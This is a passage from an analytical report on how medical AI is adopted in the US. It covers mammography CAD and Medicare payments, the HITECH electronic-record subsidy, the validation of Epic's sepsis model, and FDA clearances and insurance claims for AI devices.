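Counting facilities gives different numbers again. *Utilization of Computer-Aided Detection for Digital Screening Mammography in the United States* (2017) reports surveys of three random samples of 400 of the country's roughly 8,500 mammography facilities. Among digital facilities, 91.4 per cent used CAD in 2008, 90.2 per cent in 2011 and 92.3 per cent in 2016. This share barely changed because it excludes film-only facilities, which were disappearing. The number of digital facilities in the sample rose from 140 in 2008 to 388 in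 2016. As a share of all 400, digital facilities with CAD rose from 32 per cent in 2008 to 60 per cent in 2011 and 90 per cent in 2016. These shares are minimums for CAD use, because film facilities could have CAD too.

In 2008, radiologists used CAD on three-quarters of Medicare mammograms, though perhaps a third to a half of facilities had it. Large centres probably bought it first.

### How much the payment explains

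The timing suggests that Medicare payment mattered a great deal. Use of CAD stayed under 5 per cent for the three years before payment began and reached 27 per cent two years after. The switch to digital machines, which made CAD easier to install because nobody had to scan film, can't explain that first jump. *CAD adoption up after Medicare coverage decision* (Nafziger, 2010) reports that the increase was in film mammograms. Digital machines probably did help later.

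Buyers also became able to recover the price of a CAD system with fewer mammograms. At Medicare's 2003 rate of $19.13 per mammogram, a centre needed about 9,400 mammograms to earn back the ImageChecker's original list price, before running costs. By 2007 some systems cost $50,000, and Medicare still paid around $20 extra per mammogram according to California Healthline, so a centre could earn back the price of one of these systems with 2,500. Private offices, whose owners keep the profit, used CAD on 81 per cent of Medicare screening mammograms in 2008, compared with 70 per cent in hospitals.

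Some radiologists told Nafziger they doubted that money would influence the decision to use CAD, and Fenton noted that the fee was meant to cover the work of looking twice. Competition probably also contributed to adoption, since rival products reached the market and prices fell. Medicare's spending suggests that the size of the fee mattered less once a system was in place. In 2008 Medicare paid $33.7 million for CAD on 4.3 million screening mammograms, or about $8 each. That was less than half the 2003 rate, yet use had kept growing.

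### What later studies found

The first large test of CAD in ordinary practice was published in April 2007, when most Medicare mammograms already went through CAD. Fenton's team used records of 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities introduced CAD during those years, so the team could compare them before and after the change, and with the 36 that never had it.

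At the seven facilities, specificity, the share of women without cancer who got a normal result, fell from 90.2 to 87.2 per cent. Biopsies rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that the radiologist flagged, rose from 80.4 to 84 per cent, but this could easily have been chance, since only 156 women with cancer had a mammogram read with CAD. The number of cancers found per 1,000 women hardly changed, from 4.15 to 4.20. Across all 43 facilities, overall accuracy was lower with CAD, with a c-statistic of 0.87 against 0.92 without it.

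Defenders of CAD reasonably objected that the radiologists had used the software for only 18 months on average and may still have been learning to use it, and that the mammograms were on film.

A much larger study answered both objections in 2015. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* singles it out among assessments of CAD. The study used 625,625 digital mammograms from 323,973 women, which 271 radiologists in the consortium's network read between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists used CAD for about 496,000 of the readings. The researchers adjusted for age, time since the last mammogram and other differences between the women.

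| Measure | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Of these, early cancers still inside the milk ducts | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant, and finding more of these early cancers may not be a benefit because some would never have caused harm. Excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity was lower with it (83.3 per cent) than without it (89.6 per cent).

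That last result comes from a subgroup and may be due to chance. The study was also observational, so radiologists could have used CAD more on difficult cases. But the software could plausibly do harm, because radiologists in an earlier experiment were less likely to report a visible mass when CAD had not marked it.

This may also explain why the early studies looked so much better. In a study like Freer and Ulissey's, the radiologist commits to a reading before seeing the marks, which under the study's rules can only add cancers. This design can't detect whether radiologists read less carefully when they expect a second check, but comparing whole practices with and without CAD can. The disagreement continued, and Masud and colleagues cite a review in which adding CAD to a single reader raised sensitivity in most studies. However, the practice comparisons come closer to what patients got.

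### Why use did not fall

The researchers who surveyed facilities expected CAD use to decline after 2007, as successive papers from the consortium reported unfavorable results. But the share of digital facilities using CAD was the same in 2016 as in 2008.

One reason centres kept using computer-aided detection is that the payments continued. Medicare paid about $7 per mammogram by 2015 and many private insurers paid more than $20, for a total of over $400 million a year. A centre that stopped would have lost income and saved little, since it already owned the software. The marks were also easy to ignore. Retson and Eghtedari cite a study in which radiologists found up to 88 per cent of them easy to dismiss.

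Some radiologists used CAD without thinking that it improved cancer detection. Masud and colleagues describe a 2010 survey of 257 radiologists in which 55 per cent thought that CAD improved detection and 74 per cent thought that a second radiologist did. Insurers paid for CAD but not for a second radiologist. More than three-quarters of those surveyed used CAD on at least some screening mammograms, while 72 per cent never had a second radiologist read them.

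Some users valued CAD for other reasons. Stamatia Destounis, a radiologist in Rochester, New York, told Diagnostic Imaging that CAD "does not get tired" and makes the reader stop and look again. That may well be true of some readers, but the benefit should have shown up in the 2015 comparison.

In Britain, by contrast, where two people normally read each mammogram, replacing one of them with CAD cost an extra £227 per 1,000 women in busy units and £590 in small ones, because equipment, training and further tests cost more than CAD saved in reading time.

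Separate payment for CAD in the United States ended on 1 January 2017. EmblemHealth (2016), an insurer, told doctors that the two billing codes for CAD no longer existed and that the new mammography codes included it. Medicare kept its own mammography codes for another year, with CAD written into their descriptions, and raised the fees for them. The last facility survey took place nine months before the change, so it can't show whether centres would have dropped CAD without the extra money. Claims can't show it either, because a centre now bills the same code with or without the software.

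### The deep-learning successors

Newer AI programs do the same job as older CAD, but they are more accurate and use far more data. Retson and Eghtedari write that programmers had to define what a suspicious spot looks like for older CAD, while a deep-learning program works out the features itself from thousands of examples. This slightly overstates the difference, since the ImageChecker also used neural networks, the technique behind deep learning. By March 2023, there were 22 cleared AI products for breast imaging in the US, the earliest from 2016.

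Unlike CAD, these programs have also had a large randomised trial of what happens to women after screening. The Swedish MASAI trial, whose final results appeared as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), assigned 105,934 women either to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc, one radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also highlighted suspicious areas, as CAD did.

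The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening and before the next one is due. They include cancers that screening missed. HealthDay (2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 cancers against 93, with about 53,000 women in each group. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI was no worse than two radiologists by more than a set margin, and it did. The difference of 11 cancers is too small to prove that AI was better.

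Lund University, which ran the trial, reports that radiologists using AI found 29 per cent more cancers at screening and had 44 per cent less reading to do. An earlier analysis found no increase in false alarms. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) also reports 16 per cent fewer invasive interval cancers. The trial did not measure deaths, and it tested one version of one company's program in one country.

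Where a national programme runs screening, a single decision could bring AI to every centre, much as a decision by the transplant network's board did with MELD. According to ecancer, the MASAI researchers think their findings could justify such a decision, particularly where radiologists are scarce. Cutting nearly half the reading work would save a lot of money in a programme that pays two people to read each mammogram. Most American radiologists already read alone, so there is usually no second reading to cut, and the case for AI in the US has to rest on finding more cancers.

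American use of the new programs is still growing. AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* reports a 2026 survey of 215 members of the Society of Breast Imaging, in which 47 per cent had implemented AI for detecting breast cancer, 11 per cent planned to and 42 per cent had not. Radiologists who answer a survey about AI may be keener on it than those who don't, and someone who uses it on a tenth of mammograms counts the same as someone who uses it on all of them. The 47 per cent is therefore more comparable to the facility figures for CAD than to the claims figures, and it doesn't establish routine use.

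People who used AI were less enthusiastic about it than those who did not. Among non-users, 59 per cent expected it to reduce the number of women called back, but only 35 per cent of users said it had. For biopsies, the figures were 36 and 9 per cent.

Cost was the most common obstacle, named by 53 per cent of respondents. CAD faced the same obstacle until Congress removed it. According to *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*, insurers are highly unlikely to pay extra for radiology software again.

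## Electronic health records and the Epic sepsis model

Mammography centres had to buy and install CAD as a separate system, but many newer algorithms reach hospitals inside the electronic health record, the software in which staff keep notes, prescriptions and test results. The record's supplier can add a risk score, which its customers can then switch on. This became possible only once most hospitals had electronic records, which took decades and a very large subsidy.

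### Forty slow years, then a subsidy

A few American hospitals began keeping patient records on computers around 1970. According to *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals*, 9.4 per cent of the country's non-federal hospitals had adopted an electronic record system in 2008. By 2015 the figure was 83.8 per cent.

Part of that jump comes from the definition. Researchers counted a hospital in 2008 only if it had at least a "basic" system, which brought together patient details, medications, clinicians' notes and test results. A hospital that showed test results on screen but kept its notes on paper counted as having no system. *Pre-pandemic assessment* looked at each function separately and found that the average one was in place at 36 per cent of hospitals in 2009 and 91 per cent in 2019. The definition also changed in 2014, when the national series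 in *The Evolution of Health Information Technology for Enhanced Patient-Centric Care* began counting systems that meet federal certification rules. Still, hospitals moved from mostly paper to mostly electronic records within about a decade.

In 2009 Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act, which paid hospitals and doctors who installed an electronic record system and met the government's criteria for "meaningful use" of it. *Barriers to Electronic Health Record Adoption* reports that the programme also penalised those who did not take part and provided $657 million for 62 regional centres to promote adoption. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2017) put the incentive programme at $27 billion. Of this, $21 billion went to acute care hospitals, according to Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*.

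President George W. Bush had expected electronic records everywhere by 2014, but *Adoption Factors of the Electronic Health Record* reports that only 55 per cent of providers had met the Act's requirements by the end of that year.

### What the money changed

Researchers disagreed about how much of the jump the Act had caused, since hospitals might have bought better and cheaper software anyway. Adler-Milstein and Jha (2017) tested this by comparing 4,268 hospitals eligible for the Act's payments with 851 ineligible ones, before the payments (2008 to 2010) and after they began (2011 to 2015). According to Becker's Hospital Review, only short-term acute care hospitals, which treat emergencies and perform surgery, could claim the money, while others, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals, could not. The University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records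 delivers dramatic results* (2017) gives the yearly gains.

| Hospitals | Points gained per year, 2008–10 | Points gained per year, 2011–15 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible for payments | 3.2 | 14.2 | +11.0 |
| Not eligible | 0.1 | 3.3 | +3.2 |

Adoption sped up in both groups, but by 7.8 points a year more at hospitals eligible for the payments than at ineligible ones. This matches the 8-point effect of the payments reported in Relias Media's *HITECH Incentives Made a Difference in Hospital EHR Adoption* (2017).

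This comes close to a natural experiment, in which events divide people or organisations into groups much as a researcher would. Congress paid hospitals by type rather than at random, as a real experiment would have, but the rule did not depend on how keen a particular hospital was on computers, and a hospital could hardly change its type to qualify. Eligible and ineligible hospitals went through the same recession and could buy from the same vendors, so the ineligible ones give an idea of what would have happened without the money.

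The comparison is weaker than an experiment because psychiatric and general hospitals differ in more than their eligibility for the subsidy. Ineligible hospitals had barely started adopting electronic records before 2011, while adoption at eligible ones was already rising by 3 points a year. New technology often spreads faster once it has a foothold, so some of the 7.8 points may reflect acceleration that would have happened without the subsidy. The comparison could also understate the subsidy's effect if some ineligible hospitals belonged to groups that used subsidised systems throughout.

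If 9.4 per cent of eligible hospitals had a system in 2008 and the share grew by 3.2 points a year, it reached about 16 per cent by 2010. At the actual pace of 14.2 points a year after that, it would have reached half in 2012 or 2013. At the old pace, it would have taken until about 2021, and at the 6.4 points a year that ineligible hospitals reached, until 2015 or 2016. By this rough calculation, the payments brought the halfway mark forward by three to eight years, at a cost of nearly $5 million per eligible hospital. The calculation assumes steady growth, which is a crude description of how technology spreads, but the range is probably about right.

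Health Data Management goes further, stating that the adoption would not have happened without the federal money. That is doubtful, because adoption also grew at hospitals that were ineligible for the payments. But the payments clearly turned a wait of many years into a short one, much as Medicare's fee did for CAD. The base rate from electronic records is therefore four decades if the count starts with the first systems, or four years if it starts with the Act.

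### A warning score inside the record

Epic Systems was one of the main suppliers of these records, and it had 41.3 per cent of the American inpatient market in 2025 (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, 2026). It also offers its customers a set of prediction models, the best known of which predicts sepsis.

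Sepsis is an extreme reaction to an infection in which the body damages its own organs. About 1.7 million American adults develop it each year and about 270,000 die, according to Pew's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. Early treatment helps, but no single test can confirm sepsis, and its early signs are easy to confuse with those of other illnesses. Federal agencies also judge hospitals on their sepsis rates, which gives hospitals another reason to want a warning system.

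Epic's model is an assistive tool, like CAD. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of developing sepsis and updates it throughout the hospital stay. When the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen, the software can alert a nurse or doctor.

*Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) describes how Epic built its sepsis model from the records of three health systems. Epic used penalised logistic regression, which estimates a probability. The penalty shrinks the weight on each fact about a patient, so that chance patterns in the training data have less effect on the result. These facts included age, existing illnesses, vital signs, blood results, procedures and medications. The weights were fixed, so a small rural hospital and a large teaching hospital used the same formula.

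### How the answer got into the score

To train a sepsis model, developers have to label which past patients had sepsis and when it began. Karandeep Singh, who helped lead the best-known test of Epic's model, explained the company's choices in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified cases from billing codes, although hospitals differ in how they bill, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or blood tests.

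Antibiotics were also one of the model's inputs. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2 pm and orders antibiotics. The order raises the patient's next score, at 2:15. If the hospital later bills the stay as sepsis, an evaluation that compares scores with bills will count the case as one the model found, although the doctor found it first. This problem is called leakage, because the model's inputs contain part of the answer it is supposed to predict. A leaky model can look accurate on old records but give staff very little new information.

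The Epic sepsis model's measured accuracy depends on which scores an evaluation counts. In the lecture *Why Health AI Implementations Fail*, Singh reports that the model's c-statistic at Michigan's hospital was 0.63 using only scores from before sepsis began, and 0.80 when scores from up to three hours afterwards were included. Most of the apparent skill in the higher figure came from hours when treatment was often already under way.

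Bennett and colleagues had seen a sign of the same problem in Colorado. Their health system licensed the model in 2017, and they studied 8,206 stays at five of its hospitals from June to October that year. The model beat the hospitals' existing warning score, with a c-statistic of 0.73 against 0.62. But it typically flagged patients seven hours after staff had drawn the first blood sample for lactate, a test that doctors order when they suspect sepsis. The model did not run in emergency departments, which could explain some of the delay. The study also used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, so 0.73 may overstate the model's accuracy.

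### The Michigan test

According to Pew, 170 hospitals and care providers had adopted the Epic sepsis model by 2021. Pew also reported that the model did not have to go through FDA review and that nobody was responsible for monitoring it across sites. Some of the 170 were probably hospital chains, since the University of Michigan wrote that hundreds of hospitals used the model.

In June 2021 Andrew Wong, Singh and their colleagues at Michigan published the first independent validation of the model. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) describes a retrospective study of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. The team defined sepsis by criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention instead of by billing codes, and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Epic had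 reported a c-statistic of 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan team got 0.63.

Patel and colleagues list the Epic sepsis model's results at an alert threshold of 6. About 6.6 per cent of stays involved sepsis. The model flagged 33 per cent of those and wrongly flagged 17 per cent of the rest. For every 1,000 stays, it would therefore flag about 22 of the 66 with sepsis, miss the other 44, and wrongly flag about 159 without sepsis.

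| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

The model set off an alert for nearly one patient in five but missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one case. It also added little to what doctors were already doing. Pew reports that just 7 per cent of patients with sepsis were flagged by the model and had not received antibiotics in time.

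Epic objected that the researchers had not calibrated the model to their own patients, had defined sepsis differently, and had overlooked two published studies of the model's performance. The objection about definitions is fair, and Singh agreed that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms. But hospitals buy a warning system to learn about sepsis before their doctors notice it, and the Michigan definition is more useful for judging that. The objection about calibration also raises the question of why hospitals could run the model without calibrating it.

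Later studies mostly supported the Michigan findings. Patel and colleagues pooled three of them, covering 11 sites and about 923,000 patients, and found an overall score of 0.65 (confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). Results varied widely within one network of nine hospitals. At the two where sepsis was most common (about 12 per cent of patients), the model scored 0.54 and 0.56, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.72 at the hospital where sepsis was rarest. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across published validations.

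Some of Epic's other models performed about as well as the company reported. Epic reported 0.80 for its deterioration index, which predicts transfer to intensive care or death, and outside researchers got 0.79. The figures were 0.73 and 0.70 for the model that predicts readmission, and 0.89 and 0.76 for the one that predicts longer-term mortality. Hospitals could find out which of the company's figures would hold up only through independent testing.

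### Use before validation

Hospitals used the Epic sepsis model before any external validation of it was published, so the lag from validation to use was negative. The first known use was in Colorado's hospitals, which were running the model by June 2017. Bennett and colleagues published the first external validation 20 months later, in February 2019, and one of the paper's authors worked for Epic. The first independent validation came four years after the first known use. By contrast, the procedures Balas and Boren studied had a landmark trial first, followed by a long wait for routine use.

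Epic had tested the model at three sites before the Michigan study, and some customers may have checked it privately, but neither is the same as a published test on new patients that other hospitals can read. Singh said more broadly in a lecture that "implemented AI tools aren't researched." That fits Arshi and colleagues' survey, in which most models in clinical use had no later validation.

The model could spread quickly because it was part of software that hospitals already had, so they had no new machine to install. It needed neither clearance nor a billing code. The data it used were already in the record, partly thanks to HITECH, so staff had nothing extra to enter. In debates about how fast AI will spread, people often cite the model's errors, but its rapid adoption is at least as relevant.

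The speed at which hospitals adopt the model is a weaker measure of its effect on patient care. Once a hospital switches on the score for a ward, it runs automatically for every patient there, so coverage is nearly complete from the first day. But counts of installations don't measure whether nurses act on the alerts, which are wrong seven times out of eight.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the main changes. The new model uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Epic replaced billing codes with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on signs of infection together with failing organs. Hospitals also train the model on their own past patients instead of sharing one fixed formula,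 which partly addresses the company's own complaint about calibration.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems between August 2023 and March 2025. Sepsis occurred in 3.3 per cent of the visits. The new model produced the live alerts while the old one ran silently, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. They set each hospital's threshold at the score that caught 60 per cent of its sepsis cases, to make results comparable across hospitals.

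| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c-statistic | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis criteria met (hours) | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Cases caught if those left out count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

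The revised version was better than the original at every site, where the original's c-statistic ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. When the researchers counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the revised version's c-statistic fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Leakage is therefore a much smaller problem than it was.

The last two rows of the table matter more than the first. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the researchers excluded patients whose sepsis appeared in that hour before a blood count was available. This removed 30 per cent of cases at Michigan. Those cases would be missed on the ward, and counting them as missed lowers the share caught at Michigan from 60 to 42 per cent.

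Staff would still have had to look into 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the number of alerts but could not make the remaining ones more accurate.

Some of the measured accuracy may also come from the way the study defined a case. A patient counted as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and the live alerts may have prompted some clinicians to order those cultures and antibiotics. Wong and colleagues take this possibility seriously but point out that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new model arrived. Their study did not measure deaths, so it is an external validation, not an impact assessment.

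Like the original, the revised model was widely used before its first multi-centre validation was published. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it. The validation came out in February 2026, more than three years after the model's release. Two of the same researchers had published a validation in emergency care in 2025, nearly three years after the release. The hospitals in the 2026 study had at least trained the model on their own patients before switching it on.

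More than 100 organisations were still using the original version of the model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. American radiologists also kept using CAD after poor results, but unlike these hospitals, they would have lost a fee by stopping. If the organisations on the old version were as large on average as those on the new one, about 1,500 hospitals, roughly a quarter of the country's total, had one or the other.

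### How many hospitals use predictive models, and who tests them

The American Hospital Association surveys hospital chief executives nationally each year, and since 2023 it has asked whether their hospitals use predictive models. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a federal report based on this survey, found that 66 per cent of hospitals used them in 2023 and 71 per cent in 2024.

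The question covers any predictive model that shows its output in the electronic record, whether or not it uses machine learning. It gives APACHE IV, an intensive care risk score, as an example of a model without machine learning. A hospital with one such score on one ward counts the same as a hospital with fifty models. No one knows when use passed half of hospitals, because two-thirds already had a model the first time anyone asked.

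In the latest survey, from 2025, 69 per cent of hospitals used predictive models, according to Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. This is slightly lower than the figure from Chang and colleagues, but differences in method make it impossible to tell from the two figures whether use rose or fell. Richwine and colleagues counted hospitals that answered "don't know" as non-users, which lowers their figure, while Chang and colleagues left them out. The 2025 figure also includes models that run outside the record, which raises it. Generative AI had reached 77 per cent of hospitals by then, mostly as software that drafts notes from recorded consultations.

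In 2024, 90 per cent of hospitals with the market leader's record system used predictive models, against 50 per cent of other hospitals. Some of that gap reflects the kinds of hospital that buy from the market leader. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, analysed the 2023 and 2024 surveys together and found a gap of 35 percentage points between hospitals with leading vendors and the rest. After they adjusted for size, ownership, location and membership of a hospital group, the gap was 21 points. The supplier itself probably matters a good deal, since 80 per cent of the hospitals using predictive models got at least some of them from the company that supplied their record system.

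The survey also asks what share of its models a hospital has evaluated on its own patients' data, and Chang and colleagues report the answers from hospitals that use such models.

| Evaluated on local data | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: all or most models | 63% | 71% |
| Accuracy: some or few models | 17% | 11% |
| Bias: all or most models | 44% | 57% |
| Bias: some or few models | 29% | 17% |
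| Checks after installation: all or most models | not asked | 58% |

Healthcare Dive reports that another analysis of the 2023 survey found nearly the same figures, with 61 per cent testing for accuracy and 44 per cent for bias. Wealthier hospitals and those that built their own models were more likely to test.

In 2024, 82 per cent of hospitals reported testing at least some models for accuracy and another 15 per cent did not know whether they had, which leaves about 3 per cent that reported testing none. The 15 per cent is worrying because the person answering is supposed to be the one who knows most about the hospital's computer systems.

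Independent hospitals are the least likely to have tested their models. In 2024, among hospitals using predictive models, 41 per cent of independent ones had checked all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 76 per cent of those that belonged to a group. But only 37 per cent of independent hospitals use predictive models, compared with 86 per cent of hospitals in groups, so untested models are less widespread than the difference in testing suggests.

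Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and only about half responded in 2024. The survey does not cover when a hospital did its testing, what it found or whether it changed anything as a result. Michigan's hospital, which was already using the sepsis model when its researchers found that it performed poorly, would count as a hospital that tests.

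## AI devices billed to US insurers, and the case of diabetic eye screening

Hospitals could switch on Epic's sepsis model without waiting for the FDA or an insurer. Algorithms that need clearance and a billing code leave records of both steps, so researchers can compare how many algorithms reach the market with how many patients they reach.

### How many devices the FDA has cleared

The FDA's public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, including 1,230 in radiology and 154 in heart medicine, according to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). The agency authorised 18 such devices in 2016, 114 in 2020 and 335 in 2025. About half of the list dates from late 2023 or after, so the typical device has been on the market for less than three years, compared with the seven years CAD needed to reach routine use.

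The FDA's list is incomplete. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, explains that the agency compiles it from product codes and device summaries and sometimes adds older devices later. A product can be missing if its summary doesn't mention AI. Mesko reports that none of the listed devices uses generative AI.

About 96 per cent of the devices came through the 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a new clinical trial. Forty came through De Novo, the route for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk, and 21 went through premarket approval, the strict route that the first mammography software took.

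Few of these devices have had an impact assessment. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every device cleared by early December 2025 and could link 34 to a registered prospective trial, and three to a study of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. A search like this misses trials that don't name the product, and many of the devices are new. Still, three in 1,357 is a smaller share than the one in 109 that Arshi and colleagues found for published prediction models.

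### What insurance claims can count

Companies rarely share where and when customers use their products, so little is publicly known about how AI devices are used after clearance. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses billing records, because a large enough database of claims gives a date and place for each use.

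This works only for tools with their own billing code. Most radiology software has none, so the hospital bills the ordinary code for the scan whether or not software examined it. Medicare covers some stroke software through an add-on payment to hospitals, which these codes don't capture. AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded consultations, don't even go through the FDA, as Kaustav Shah, a physician who studies medical AI, told Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

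Insurance claims therefore give only a minimum count of medical AI use in general. They come much closer to a full count for a tool with its own billing code, although they still miss clinics that use it without billing.

### Two uses out of sixteen

Wu and colleagues searched 11 billion claims from January 2018 to June 2023 and found codes for 16 uses of AI.

| Use | Example product | Code dates from | Claims to June 2023 |
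|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary flow analysis | HeartFlow | 2018 | 67,306 |
| Diabetic eye screening | LumineticsCore | 2021 | 15,097 |
| Coronary plaque analysis | Cleerly | 2021 | 4,459 |
| Liver MRI analysis | LiverMultiScan | 2021 | 2,428 |
| The other twelve together | | 2022–23 | 2,220 |

The total was about 91,500 claims, or 8 in every million. Only two uses passed 10,000 claims, and five of the sixteen had one or none. The counts were low partly because half of the codes had existed for about a year or less. The database also held only about 40 per cent of American claims, mostly from commercial insurers and people under 65, so the national totals were higher.

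Coronary flow analysis uses a CT scan of the heart to build a 3D model of the coronary arteries and calculate how well blood flows through them, which helps a doctor judge how serious a narrowing is. It has no counterpart without AI, so it could get its own billing code. It also pays well. Medicare's national rate was $930.34 in an office setting, and one large private insurer's median negotiated rate in California and New York was almost the same. Hospitals that already do heart CT scans can use it without a new machine or an extra appointment.

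*AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found much the same pattern in another set of commercial claims. Use rose about twentyfold, from 335 services in 2018 to 6,939 in 2023, and coronary flow analysis made up three-quarters of all services over the period. But only 8,272 of about 16 million patients, or 5 in 10,000, had any of these services in the six years. Most of the 16 million had no condition that called for one, so this is not the rate of use among eligible cases.

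Medicare patients are older and used more of these services. *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*, by the law and consulting firm Manatt, reports 4,135 AI services in 2018 and 157,956 in 2023. A single research project may explain much of that growth. Use jumped in the third quarter of 2023, and Manatt suspects the cause was a Mayo Clinic trial of software that reads ECGs, which are electrical recordings of the heart. The billing code for that service was new in January 2023, and nearly 40,000 people had it that year, more than a third of the 105,000 Medicare patients who had any AI service.

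The rise continued. Pajerowski (2026), in *AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 21 groups of AI codes for Serif Health, which sells medical price data. In its national sample of claims, the number of patients per month rose from 6,300 in January 2024 to almost 17,000 in December 2025. By then, only about 1,000 providers a month were billing for these services, while more than 200,000 provider groups had an agreed price for them with an insurer. The two counts use different identifiers, and an agreed price may mean only that the code is on an insurer's standard list. Even so, far more clinics evidently could have billed than did.

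### Waiting for Medicare to pay

A code lets a clinic send a bill, but the insurer can still refuse to pay it. Morton, in *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims*, reports a study of radiologists' claims for AI sold as software as a service (SaaS). Radiologists submitted 83,392 of these claims between 2018 and 2023, and Medicare denied 52.6 per cent of them. In 2023, it paid about one-third of that year's claims.

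| Period | Claims submitted | Claims paid | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,507 | 424 | 28% |
| 2019–22 | 28,299 | 22,097 | 78% |
| 2023 | 53,586 | 17,014 | 32% |

The middle row, calculated by subtracting the other two from the totals, suggests that Medicare paid most of these claims for several years, then denied most of a much larger number in 2023. The data don't include reasons, but the researchers attribute the denials to inconsistent national and regional rules on what Medicare covers. That would be consistent with a surge in claims for newer services that few regions had yet agreed to pay for. Coronary flow analysis accounted for nine in ten paid claims over the whole period. Because of the denials, a count of paid claims for 2023 would miss two-thirds of what radiologists did.

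*Time From Authorization by the US Food and Drug Administration to Medicare* (Sexton, Perl and colleagues, 2023) provides the best benchmark for the lag from FDA authorisation to Medicare coverage. The study started with 281 devices and tests that the FDA authorised between 2016 and 2019, nearly all through De Novo or premarket approval. Of these, 110 were things Medicare doesn't pay for separately, such as surgical supplies, and 107 could use existing codes and coverage. The other 64 needed new coverage.

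Sexton and colleagues counted a device as covered once it had a national Medicare decision, favourable decisions from at least three of the seven regional contractors that handle Medicare claims, or a permanent billing code of its own. By the end of 2022, 28 of the 64 devices were covered. The median wait was 5.7 years, a survival estimate based on all 64 devices rather than only the 28 covered. Its confidence interval has a lower limit of 4.4 years but no upper limit, because too few devices had gained coverage to calculate one.

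Within five years, 68 per cent of devices from companies with at least 200 employees had coverage, compared with 19 per cent of devices from smaller companies. Stronger clinical evidence at authorisation seemed to help a little, with 49 per cent of those devices covered compared with 28 per cent of the others, but there were so few devices that this difference could be due to chance.

This benchmark fits AI software only loosely. Sexton and colleagues left out software that falls outside Medicare's benefit categories, and only 61 of the 1,614 AI devices on the FDA's list came through De Novo or premarket approval. One of those 61 is the first autonomous eye exam for people with diabetes.

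### An eye exam without an eye doctor

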